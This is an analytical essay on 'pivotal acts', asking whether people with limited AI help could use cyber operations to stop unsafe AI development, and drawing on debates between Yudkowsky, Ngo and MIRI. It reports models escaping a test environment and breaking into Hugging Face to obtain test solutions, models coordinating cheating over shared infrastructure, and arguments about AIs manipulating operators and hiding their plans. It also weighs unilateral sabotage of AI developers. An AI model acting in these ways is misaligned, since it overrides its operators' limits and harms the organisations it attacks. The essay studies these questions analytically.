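# Pivotal acts and limited AI assistance: could a human actor with AI help in cyber operations stop unsafe AI from being built?

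## Background: competing AI developers, alignment and computer security

In AI safety, a pivotal act is an action that changes the course of AI development enough that unsafe advanced AI no longer gets built by default. The idea comes from researchers who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and who doubted that its builders could control it. Most of them thought only a superhuman AI could carry out such an act. *Pivotal Acts are easier than Alignment?* (Soareverix, 2024) questions this, suggesting that people might be able to do it through computer networks with much more modest tools, and would then never need to build the dangerous system. The post is only a few paragraphs long and presents this as a possibility worth studying, so most of the material for judging it comes from older arguments about AI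 and recent evidence about computer security.

### Why one careful developer is not enough

If an AGI built without enough care could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people, a company that builds its own systems carefully removes only one source of danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this point in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 MIRI essay, using a sponge as an example. He called a sponge "passively safe" because it is too weak to do great harm, whatever goals it might have. But building a sponge does not stop a careless rival from destroying the world six months later.

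When many developers are building AI, one developer's caution may reduce the overall risk only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If one developer eliminates its own risk, the overall risk falls to about 37 per cent. With only two developers, the same effort would roughly halve the overall risk, from just under 10 per cent to 5 per cent.

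A great deal depends on how many AGI developers there are, and Yudkowsky expects the number to grow quickly. Suitable chips are widely available and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so building AGI will take less and less computing power. In MIRI's text, five more actors can destroy the world two years after the first one can. In a September 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, Yudkowsky gave a best case in which very few actors have AGI for between three months and two years. These numbers are his guesses and do not come from a model, but the argument does not depend on their exact values. If all the large developers hold back together, they gain time, but he thinks the danger returns unless hardware and software progress stops worldwide. On this view, somebody has to use the early period, while there are few actors, to stop the rest.

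A single careless project might not be enough to cause a catastrophe if many well-behaved AGIs could protect the world against a badly behaved one. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd rejects this reply because he thinks that whoever attacks first would probably win. An AGI could hide, improve itself in secret and return with weapons that nobody had prepared for. He worries about this even if every AGI obeys its owner, since some owners will give terrible orders. The claim that the attacker would have the advantage is speculation about systems that do not exist, and the case for any pivotal act is much weaker if defence turns out to be easier than Herd supposes.

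A second difficulty is that developers who fully accept the danger may still keep developing AI, because each fears what happens if it stops alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation from game theory in which two parties do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does.

Two large AI companies have changed their safety policies to account for less careful competitors. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had promised to stop training a model if its capabilities outpaced the company's safety measures. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace,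 and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company adds that this has not happened yet. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, identifies this collective action problem as the main justification for the change. In 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026).

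In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause by a single laboratory would only change who leads. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop on the same terms, with a way for each to verify that the others had stopped. The following month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to pace development. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that signatories from four of the companies said competition kept any one company from slowing down alone.

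Companies that earn money by continuing have an obvious reason to find this argument convincing, but their own conduct doesn't entirely support it. OpenAI held back its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that no incident forced this decision and that it came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. So a laboratory can slow down alone, at least by weeks. But Anthropic continued its smaller internal research, and neither company offered to stop for as long as it might take to make AGI safe.

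Legislation could remove the dilemma by binding everyone at once. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. By early December, eleven weeks after Anthropic's chief executive first called publicly for oversight, Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed the executive's plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that only large firms can afford to follow. This record explains why an act that would need nobody's agreement appeals to someone who believes the danger is near.

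### Alignment, limited help and autonomous systems

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its operators intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Alignment is separate from capability. A model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous without being misaligned, and a misaligned model may break rules only in harmless ways. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws this distinction and then describes a case from July 2026 in which dangerous capability and misalignment occurred together. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyber operations. The models got out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the solutions to the test. They were pursuing a goal their operators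 had given them, but nobody had asked them to do it this way, and the operators would have forbidden it.

The damage a misaligned system can do depends partly on how much people let it do unsupervised. Limited assistance means help from a restricted AI to people who choose the goal, make the decisions and take the actions themselves. With a route planner, for example, the driver picks the destination, sees the suggested route and can ignore it, and a bad suggestion leads to a detour. An autonomous system chooses and carries out long sequences of actions with little human direction. For example, a software assistant told to organise a family holiday, with access to its owner's email, calendar and bank card, might compare flights, pay deposits, write to the hotel and rebook if a connection is cancelled. The owner may not look at the result until the bill arrives, so a misunderstanding at the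 start can affect dozens of steps before anyone notices it.

Much real use falls between these two. For example, a programmer who skims a thousand lines of AI-written code before approving them is formally in charge but may be deciding very little. "Limited" can also mean that a system is weak overall, that it is strong in only one narrow field, or that it is strong in general but lacks permission to act.

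In the 2021 debate, Ngo suggested that using an AI for alignment research seemed less dangerous because the AI would broadly be solving intellectual problems rather than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world, even if its makers consider the work purely intellectual. A plan written by a powerful mind with bad aims still has its effect when a person carries it out. A human decision-maker is therefore a safeguard only to the extent that they can tell good advice from bad, which gets harder as the advice goes further beyond what they could have worked out themselves.

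An AI is easy to make safe if it doesn't have to do anything important. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment theory, gives Google Maps as an example of a system that is absolutely safe but could never be used for a pivotal act. According to the entry, the hard part for limited AI is finding an act that is important enough and that an AI could help with while still being much safer to build than a general AI.

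### Computer security

A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that an attacker could use. Large organisations have many of them. For example, UA.News reports that Anthropic dealt with more than 18,000 in its own systems during its security work of late 2026.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that a system's maintainers do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found zero-days that had been in widely used software for nearly two decades.

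A patch is a software change that closes a vulnerability. It protects only the machines it is installed on, and it may fix only the flaw it was written for. Some weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI discovered that models in training were using shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating. It patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training, but according to CSIS, the models recreated their communication channel within days.

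An isolated network has no connections to the internet or other outside networks, or only a few that its owners watch closely. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters of computers to make the models harder to steal. OpenAI's test environment was also supposed to be isolated.

A backup is a copy of data or software that the owner keeps apart from the original to restore the system after a failure or an attack. Backups matter to the claim under study because an owner who has them may recover in days from damage that would otherwise be permanent.

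None of these measures makes a system completely secure. Whether they are enough depends on the attacker, who could be anyone from a bored teenager to the intelligence service of a large state, with its own specialists and years to spend. Professionals therefore describe security by the strongest attacker that a system can withstand, and RAND, an American research organisation, has a graded scale for this. Anthropic similarly recommends that developers of the most capable systems defend against the strongest plausible attackers who are not under a credible safety regime. It adds that developers under such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats.

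The attacker's starting point also determines how much an AI can add, which specialists call uplift. CSIS describes a threshold at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, who needs skill, money, staff, access and tools to reach it. A state already has most of these and a novice has hardly any, so the same AI model may get the state past the threshold but leave the novice far below it. What counts as "limited AI help" therefore depends on who is being helped. The threshold also shifts because defenders use AI too. In a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, automated systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches.

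### The claim in three steps

With these terms in hand, the claim comes apart into three steps.

1. At the present level of computer security, people with limited AI help could carry out a pivotal act through computer networks.
2. An AI weak enough to give only that help is easier to keep aligned than a strong autonomous system.
3. The act would prevent unsafe AI for long enough to matter.

All three concern feasibility. An act that met every one of them could still be a crime, or start a war.

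Any of the three steps can fail even if the other two hold. The first could fail because a harmless and perfectly obedient AI might still not help people enough to get past the defenses of the systems that matter. It also depends on the current state of computer security, so whether it holds can change as vulnerabilities are fixed.

The second step fails if the missing skill is found only in an AI that its operators cannot trust. The models in the Hugging Face case were good at cyber operations but did not stay within the limits of their task, the combination that this step needs to avoid. They were also autonomous systems from a leading developer, so the case is limited evidence about a weaker model that answers a human expert's questions.

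The third step could fail even if the operation succeeded, because the developers might rebuild. They would still have their knowledge, their money and perhaps their backups. How long the delay needs to last depends on what the time is for. A one-year delay would help a lot if researchers were a year away from reliable alignment, or governments a year away from an enforceable agreement, but not much if they needed twenty years. Herd thinks sabotage of existing projects would have to be followed by elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones, which is a far larger undertaking than the sabotage.

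The steps also conflict with one another. A small act requires little from the AI but probably delays unsafe AI only briefly. A lasting one has to overcome isolated networks and backups and then keep new projects from starting, and the more of that work the AI has to do, the less it resembles the weak, easily controlled helper of the second step. Someone who gave each step a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, would put the chance of all of them holding at one in eight. MIRI would put it lower. Yudkowsky denies that any AI is both weak enough to be passively safe and strong enough to help people do something this large that they cannot already do without it.

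## 2015 to 2021: how the pivotal act was defined

Whether a weak AI could help people carry out a pivotal act depends on how large an effect the act must have. Yudkowsky defined this threshold in Arbital's entry on the pivotal act. Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a forum post about the misuse of the term, dates the entry to 2015 but remembers hearing people discuss the idea only from 2020.

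Arbital defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky presumably chose such a long span because hardly anything people do today will still matter by then, but he thinks the outcome of AGI will. The entry also gives a definition that is easier to apply, in which a pivotal act either settles matters in humanity's favour or drastically raises the chance of a good outcome.

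### A term guarded against stretching

Yudkowsky called the term "guarded", meaning that he expected people to stretch it and asked them not to. He had in mind arguments where someone proposes a project because it might save the world, a critic shows that it probably wouldn't, and the proposer replies that it is still relevant because it indirectly helps with something that matters, which could be said of almost any project.

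Yudkowsky's first test case is an untrusted AI, confined so that it can only prove theorems its operators chose beforehand, in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. A program checks each proof and then deletes it, so the operators learn only that the theorem is provable. This oracle may well be safe, but nobody knows of a theorem whose provability would save the world. Its defenders could argue that it would help alignment research by advancing mathematics. Yudkowsky answers that mathematics has a great many other inputs, so one more would hardly change the odds. If a reader found a use for the oracle that changed the situation, MIRI would make it a research priority.

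In the second case, a funder who fears extinction offers grants for AI safety, and researchers propose papers they know they can finish, such as one on lorry drivers losing their jobs to self-driving vehicles. Unemployment could slow economic growth, which could make countries more hostile and an AI arms race harder to avoid. Each step may be right, but the final effect is tiny, and the funder pays for work that academics would have done anyway.

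In the case that passes the test, an AI is not allowed to model human minds in any detail but can build molecular machines. Its operators tell it to make a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. They upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so a decade of research takes under nine hours. The world is not yet safe, because the researchers may still fail to solve alignment, but Arbital counts the upload as pivotal because it changes what success depends on. Without the AI, the fifty would not have been uploaded and would have worked at the same speed as everyone they were racing.

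A pivotal act can therefore leave most of the work undone. But an event can do a great deal of damage without being important in this sense. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, self-driving cars all malfunction at once and run down many pedestrians. People bury their dead and move on, though the event may have some effect on later AI development.

### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky also compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. A few cards are aces, which represent superintelligences, and the many others are lesser AIs such as chess programs and voice assistants. Red aces are good and black aces are catastrophic. Dealing continues until an ace turns up, or some other card that stops the game. A voice assistant doesn't stop the game, so in this metaphor an ace can still turn up after companies that have no interest in general AI sell voice assistants, even though some people find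 those companies' priorities reassuring.

A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. One that raised it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, and one that slowed the dealing by 1% would be far from pivotal. A joker that kept all aces from appearing would be enormously significant but not necessarily good, since it would prevent the red ones too.

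A short calculation shows why speed matters so little here. Suppose each card has a chance *a* of being an ace, and a share *r* of the aces are red. A given card is then a red ace with probability *ar* and a black ace with probability *a*(1 − *r*), so the chance that the first ace to appear is red is *ar* / (*ar* + *a*(1 − *r*)) = *r*. Because *a* cancels out, making aces rarer, like dealing more slowly, delays the end of the game but doesn't change the odds.

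Delay helps only if the share of red aces rises in the meantime. Suppose the share is 10% and alignment researchers raise it by four percentage points a year. A one-year delay then brings it to 14%, a ten-year delay to 50% and a twenty-year delay to 90%. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to any cyber operation that delays AI projects.

### What counts and what doesn't

Arbital sorts a number of imagined events by these standards.

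| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Potentially pivotal | Raising human intelligence well beyond that of the smartest people alive; a limited AGI that uploads people and runs them at high speed, prevents all hostile superintelligences, or builds nanotechnology that leads directly to one of these results |
| Borderline | A unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies; a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 |
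| Not pivotal | Curing cancer; proving the Riemann hypothesis; making a billion dollars on the stock market; a very expensive and unreliable way to add 5 IQ points to people who are already very clever |

The first item needs no AI, so people could in principle carry out a pivotal act without it. The item closest to a cyber operation is preventing hostile superintelligences. Yudkowsky doesn't require this prevention to be permanent, and he calls temporary prevention the nicer case, as long as the collateral damage is acceptable.

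The entry classes world government as borderline, which is surprising because few political changes could be larger. It gives no reason. One plausible reason is that monitoring would slow AI development without making any unsafe AI safe, and governments can fall.

### One act and as little else as possible

Yudkowsky gives two reasons why it is hard to find a pivotal act for which a limited, much safer AI would be enough.

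First, most acts worth doing need general intelligence. To design a brain scanner, an AI would need physics, biology, engineering and long-range planning, and a system with all of those abilities could do many other things. Second, an AI told to prevent hostile superintelligences while causing only acceptable damage has to know what damage people would accept, which may depend on nearly everything they care about.

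A "limited" AI in these examples can still be powerful. The AI that builds the brain scanner is not allowed to think about minds in detail, but it is a better engineer than any human. The proposal to act through computer networks instead requires an act in which people do most of the work. If such an act exists, people would supply the general intelligence and judge the damage themselves, which would reduce both of Yudkowsky's difficulties.

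### MIRI's plan for a minimal aligned AGI

MIRI published its own version of this reasoning in a fundraising appeal on 1 December 2017 (MIRI, 2017). It started from a good long-run future and worked backwards, asking at each stage what most likely had to come before it.

In its appeal, MIRI argued that humanity would need a stable period to work out what future it wants, because anyone who decides this in a hurry is likely to get it catastrophically wrong. First, some new technology would have to end the "acute risk period", in which somebody's AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before anything else that could end this period, so it concluded that an AGI would probably have to develop the technology, by carrying out a fairly small set of concrete tasks in science and engineering. It therefore argued that the developers should build a "minimal aligned AGI",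 an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed to end the risk period. The appeal doesn't use the phrase "pivotal act", but ending the acute risk period would be one.

The project would also need tight security, trustworthy leadership, and a large enough lead to spend time on safety, and its developers would have to understand in detail what each part of their system was computing. MIRI didn't believe that any such project existed. It also expected that most kinds of AGI could not be aligned after they were built without years of delay, so its own research aimed to get developers to choose designs that are easier to understand.

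Some readers mistook all this for a plan by MIRI to build an AGI. Others misread "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned" and thought MIRI was recommending a weak system as a substitute for hard work on safety. In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that the chain described the least surprising way for things to go well, and that developers should keep the system minimal in addition to making safety their top priority. Each further capability is one more thing that developers could fail to align. If they had, say, an independent 90% chance of getting each capability right, they would have a 73% chance of getting all three right in a system with three capabilities, but only a 35% chance of getting all ten right in a system with ten.

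An exchange under Bensinger's post bears on the claim that a weaker AI is easier to keep aligned. A reader asked whether developers could leave a known safety problem unsolved and keep the system below the level of ability at which they expected trouble. The reply was that developers who have to rely heavily on this approach with their first AGI are probably in a really bad position. It said they should want a system that never searches for solutions to problems they don't want solved. A system that searches and fails only for lack of hardware is much riskier, because it may be more capable than they thought.

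This warning was about AGI, but it is serious for anyone who relies on an AI's weakness to keep it safe. Someone who uses a narrow tool with well-measured abilities is less likely to be surprised by it. How well anyone can measure those abilities is an empirical question.

Another reader pointed out that MIRI had once hoped to build a "Sovereign", an AI that would look after the long-term future by itself, and had never explained why it now preferred to start with a system for limited tasks. MIRI later changed its priorities again, and said in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it expected to put policy and communications ahead of research and hoped for an international agreement between major governments.

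### November 2021: disasters no longer count

Until late 2021, an event counted as "pivotal" if it decided the outcome in either direction, so both building an AI that destroyed the world and preventing one qualified. *Pivotal Acts*, an index of posts on the discussion forum LessWrong, dates the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky to 15 November 2021. The next day an editor changed the Arbital entry, with Yudkowsky's agreement, so that only events with good outcomes counted. Bad ones were now called "existential catastrophes", and "astronomically significant event" now covers both.

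The editor changed the definition because destroying the world looks drastically easier than saving it. Under the old wording, someone who asked for the easiest pivotal act could correctly be told to build a careless AI. The new wording excludes disasters and sets a high bar. One reader concluded that even a nuclear strike on every chip factory on Earth would only be a borderline case.

The debate made the term popular, but most people seem to have picked up its meaning from context. In June 2022 Raemon complained that people were using it for anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a plan for using the extra time. For example, a six-year delay is enough if there is a second plan that works as long as humanity survives those six years. Without such a plan, the delay must be able to last as long as researchers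 need. The commenter preferred an open-ended delay, because people who promise something very novel within a fixed number of years are often wrong.

Raemon answered that the people he had in mind had no second plan, and that some had seemed surprised to learn they needed one. Another commenter's second plan was to delay AGI by ten years and spend that time on alignment. The commenter expected alignment to be much easier once researchers know what AGI looks like, but not easy enough to finish within a six-month lead.

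The term's meaning has also changed in other ways. In *Pivotal Acts might Not be What you Think they are* (2023), Johannes C. Mayer found that many people took it to mean using an AGI to take over the world. *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an online introduction, gives the typical meaning as a unilateral act that uses powerful AI, usually to delay AI progress. Arbital's definition requires neither powerful AI nor acting alone.

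Not everyone accepted that Yudkowsky was entitled to protect the definition of "pivotal act". One of Raemon's readers gave up on the Arbital entry because it seemed to present the usage of perhaps half a dozen people at MIRI as that of a whole field. Another blamed the choice of such an exciting phrase, and thought a duller one, such as "gigayear benefit", would have needed less protection.

### Whether the concept is any use

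One reply to Raemon went further and suggested dropping the term, because it artificially divides a continuous range of actions. In the deck of cards example, eighty separate gains of one percentage point would raise the share of red aces from 10% to 90% without anyone performing a pivotal act.

The same commenter thought the concept encourages dreaming up heroic deeds, which is mostly not how people make complex systems safe. Nuclear engineers get most of their safety from layers of defence that keep one failure from spreading, even though an armed team that stormed the Chernobyl control room in time could have prevented that disaster. AI might become safer in a similar way. If aligned systems perform better, developers would have a growing reason to work on alignment, and pressures like this could change the course of AI without any single event that looked important at the time. The commenter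 did not claim that this particular pressure would be enough.

A related complaint was that thinking in terms of pivotal acts leads people to make other sharp divisions, first between strong AI systems that can perform such acts and weak ones that can't, and then between safety tools that work on each kind. If capability is a matter of degree, this complaint applies equally to the proposal for limited AI help and to Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists, because both depend on where the line between weak and strong falls.

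Another commenter defended the concept, arguing that AGI destroys the world by default and that no gradual process will get humanity past the danger unless somebody deliberately does something large. The commenter argued that general rules about complex systems do not help people facing the exception, and that the absence of obvious pivotal acts in history proves little because history contains no AGI either. The commenter also held that concrete plans look harder than vague ones only because their difficulties are visible.

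This defence depends mostly on its first premise, which the critic partly rejects. Both sides expect a catastrophe if present trends continue, but the critic thinks a smooth change of course could avoid it. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on this wider disagreement, argues that whether people prefer "steering forces" or pivotal acts depends on how continuous they expect AI progress to be. It adds that continuous progress is not necessarily safe.

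Yudkowsky's definition allows a more modest answer, in which small gains add up. He never says that small gains are worthless, and he concedes that nobody would need the category if they could reliably measure how much each project contributes. Eighty real gains of one point would be as good as one gain of eighty. He worries that without such measurements, people will credit themselves with gains they haven't made, usually from work they wanted to do anyway. This is a good reason to be strict about evidence, but it doesn't show that large improvements will come from single acts.

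Raemon took a middle position. He thought that people who dislike the concept should stop using it rather than redefine it, and he allowed that several plans might work together even if none would work alone. But he had seen many vaguely helpful plans that wouldn't get the world out of the acute risk period even if someone carried out all of them. His critic agreed that it is worth asking where any proposal is supposed to end safely.

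## 2021 to 2022: whether an AI weak enough to be safe could do enough

On 5 and 8 September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued in a private chat channel, and Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, moderated. Ngo agreed that people would struggle to align an arbitrarily capable AI. He was less sure that they would have to do it alone, because he expected AIs to be doing most of the alignment work at some point. He proposed, as a pivotal act, having an AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considered even more dangerous than advanced engineering. He argued that anyone who could make such an AI safe could carry out some easier pivotal act first.

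This question grew out of an older disagreement about whether an AI can be very useful without being an agent, meaning a system that pursues goals by acting in the world. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute) for overlooking "tool AI", which works out options and shows them to a user, as Google Maps does with routes. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, developed a similar idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes superhuman capability spread over many separate services that each do a bounded task. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each step and can learn faster by choosing their own data and calculations.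 This is mainly a prediction about what developers will build. A small group that wants help with one task could still use a tool that performs worse than an agent, provided it is good enough for that task.

### Ngo's case: understanding a lot, pursuing little

Ngo expected an AI that learns mainly by making predictions or answering questions to lack much of what people use to pursue goals. He thought people seek power partly because they evolved in a harsh environment and in groups that rewarded power-seeking. People also inherit almost none of their parents' knowledge, so evolution favoured brains that can learn nearly anything from scratch. A neural network that learns from maths problems goes through none of this. Ngo's evidence was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, which could do a range of reasoning tasks but showed little sign of pursuing goals.

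He also thought that an AI might be able to do brilliant work for a day without being able to sustain it for a month. If developers trained it on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days, it might become very good at finding patterns in the results. But over several weeks it would forget what it was doing, because nothing in its training rewarded long-term memory. Such a system would have trouble carrying out a secret plan. People could still use it for a long project if they kept track of the project themselves and gave it one day's work at a time.

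Ngo made the related point that people might get much more out of a narrow AI than its abilities suggest, because they can fill in what it lacks. No animal evolved wheels, which a human engineer can easily make, so animals with a little human help could turn out very differently from animals on their own. This is close to the idea of limited assistance, although Ngo didn't apply it to any particular act.

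In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how much science a narrow AI could do. Yudkowsky had long used "village idiot" and "Einstein" for the two ends of human intelligence, which he considered close together on the scale of possible minds. Ngo used this comparison against him, arguing that AIs will do research better than a village idiot before anyone builds AGI. Since the idiot and Einstein have almost the same kind of brain, Ngo thought it would be a strange coincidence if narrow AI reached its limit in the small gap between them.

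Yudkowsky answered that narrow AI would probably stop improving before it reached the level of a village idiot. He thought GPT-3 could rearrange scientific sentences but couldn't do science, much like the many published papers that he believes contribute nothing. In his view, a system might debate an economics professor using points it had read online and still be unable to invent a handaxe. Ngo called this a strong prediction. It was also hard to test, because Yudkowsky had such a low opinion of peer review that even well-reviewed papers by a narrow AI wouldn't have counted against him.

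### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky responded to the idea of a useful AI with little drive by arguing that abilities that look separate often depend on the same skills. As an analogy, he said developers can't make a system very good at driving red cars without also giving it the basic ability to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. They can try to make it refuse to drive blue cars.

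His evidence came mostly from human history. The brain has a region for vision but none for designing cars, so people design cars with abilities that evolved for other purposes. Natural selection favored ancestors who were good at chipping flint and outwitting one another, and people with the same genes later built nuclear power stations. An AI that becomes good enough at engineering might similarly become good at manipulating its operators without being trained to.

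Yudkowsky thought these tasks all involve search, meaning looking through possible actions for ones that lead to a chosen result. Ngo asked about a planner that only writes plans for imaginary situations. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be noticeably less dangerous, if anyone could build it, but said that somebody could make it dangerous just by giving it a description of the real world. Soares pointed out that describing a plan still differs from carrying it out. Yudkowsky accepted this, but said that one line of code could connect the planner to the world.

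Ngo then asked whether developers could train an AI to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought that 1% would be lethal in an AI that designs molecular machines. If such an AI did the equivalent of a thousand years of human thinking, it would spend ten of those years on manipulation. A weak assistant that worked for an afternoon would spend two or three minutes on it, without much skill, which seems much less dangerous. So the argument is strongest for the powerful systems Yudkowsky had in mind.

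Soares used a laser analogy to explain why usefulness and danger are connected. A plan that changes the course of history has to keep working when things go wrong, just as a laser beam aimed at a small, distant target has to reach it despite fog that blocks the beam and mirrors that deflect it. Operators who switch the AI off act like the fog, and those who redirect it act like the mirrors, so they are asking for a plan that overcomes every obstacle except them. Soares thought this applied equally when people and an AI keep revising a plan together, because their joint plan must also correct its course to work.

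That seems right about the joint plan, but it doesn't settle how dangerous the AI is. People may handle the obstacles, noticing when something has gone wrong and deciding what to do about it, while the AI answers narrow questions. But if the work is so fast or complicated that only the AI can correct it, the AI has to handle the obstacles itself, and the difficulty returns.

Yudkowsky's claim was about what kind of mind developers would stumble on first, with current methods and little time. He didn't claim that safe, useful minds are impossible. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he repeatedly corrected summaries that left out the words "by default", and said that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build nearly any mind they liked.

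### The weak systems Yudkowsky accepted

Several of Ngo's examples seemed relatively safe to Yudkowsky. One was a pure theorem prover, similar to the confined oracle in Yudkowsky's Arbital entry. He imagined aliens offering an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Developers might then save the world with a shallow system that had memorised a huge number of proof patterns and could search through them very quickly. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out.

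He also thought that an AI at the level of a village idiot, trained only on subjects like maths, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about the Einstein level. An AI that studied data from experiments it had no part in, such as particle collider records, would be more dangerous than a theorem prover but perhaps less dangerous than an AI that designs experiments.

Limiting an AI's attention span was one of the precautions he would take himself. Operators could restrict how much the AI keeps in view, raise the limit slowly and stop as soon as it can do the job. But he warned that if anything the AI sees today depends on what it did yesterday, it may recover information that the limit should have removed. He also recalled a language model whose developers trained it on stretches of about 380 tokens, or pieces of text, and found that it could handle about 4,000. He said he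 wouldn't be surprised by a hundredfold jump after that tenfold one.

Yudkowsky conceded that people might be able to design molecular machines safely with a successor to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, if the design work took the same kind of thinking as predicting those shapes. He doubted this, because he expected the work to need new concepts, which AlphaFold cannot invent. But he called an AI that is limited to engineering and never learns enough to notice people one of the more plausible miracles anyone could name in advance.

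Yudkowsky accepted that some restricted systems could be both impressive and fairly safe, but he saw no way to save the world with them, an objection he later illustrated with a sponge. He said he could safely write a program that printed an instruction telling Ngo to save the world, but a more useful plan would have to contain something people couldn't easily have thought of. He thought the danger lay in the thinking needed to find it.

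### Why a weaker AI should be easier to align

Part of the theoretical case for weak systems is that if one does something its operators didn't want, they can usually find out, correct it and try again. Yudkowsky's greatest worry about strong systems is that the first serious failure kills everyone, so nobody learns from it. Weakness makes a failure survivable, though no less likely. To that extent, a weak system needs less alignment than a strong one, but that doesn't mean it is easier to align.

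A weak system may also be worse at hiding its actions and thoughts. In follow-up comments with Bensinger and Tallinn, Yudkowsky described how an AI might progress from repeating whatever worked before to imagining new plans, and then to planning over long periods. After that, it might learn to conceal its actions because people react to them, and finally to conceal its thoughts. He thought it more likely than not that an AI would work out the advantage of taking over before it realised it should hide this from its operators, which would leave a period when they could see the problem.

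Yudkowsky also expected operators to respond badly to the warning, by training the visible plotting away and taking the improvement for success, when the AI might only have learned to avoid the plots they can detect. One precaution would be to keep the AI from predicting how people think about one another, but language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which is full of people guessing what others think.

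The follow-ups contain another objection, which applies especially to weak systems. Some people hope that AIs will be poor at carrying skills over from one subject to another, because an AI good at engineering would then stay bad at manipulation. Yudkowsky pointed out that such an AI may also be poor at carrying over its safety training. It might behave well in every test and then fail to recognise that the same restraint applies in a situation as unfamiliar as a pivotal act.

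An AI's weakness also doesn't limit what people do on its advice. If a weak AI wrongly tells a group that its operation will do no lasting harm, the damage depends on the operation rather than on the AI's abilities. How real models of different strengths behave is an empirical question that neither side could settle in 2021.

### "Melt all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's example of how much power a pivotal act takes was melting all GPUs, the chips on which developers train most AI systems. An AGI would design microscopic machines that copy themselves in the open air, spread around the world and destroy only these chips.

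In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky said he didn't plan to melt GPUs. He thought aligning an AI to do it would be needlessly hard, because the machines that did the melting would have to work in a very complicated environment. He had a different act in mind, which he didn't name. He thought aligning an AI for that act would be easier, but that the act would be just as unacceptable politically. The example of melting GPUs let him discuss the power required and the likely public reaction without defending a real proposal.

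A reader asked why machines that recognise GPUs would be harder to align than self-driving cars, since engineers could give them simple rules and test them in isolation. Another replied that the danger comes from the AI that designs the machines. The first reader then suggested giving that AI only knowledge of physics and chemistry, so that it would know very little about people. Such an AI would be limited in the sense used here, but it would still have to be better at engineering than anyone alive.

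In 2022 Yudkowsky called the example a mild overestimate of the power needed. If it were the exact minimum, he said, it would be the correct answer to what to do, and he couldn't deny wanting to do it. Somewhat less power would therefore be enough, though he didn't say how much less. A proposal for limited help would meet this standard if it stopped other developers for long enough, even by means less powerful than self-copying machines.

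### The claim that no weak pivotal act exists

Ngo suggested two acts that might need less power. An AI could help monitor every possible AGI project well enough that the United States and China could work on a joint project without suspecting each other of secretly racing. Or it could produce evidence of the danger that would frighten world leaders into slowing development.

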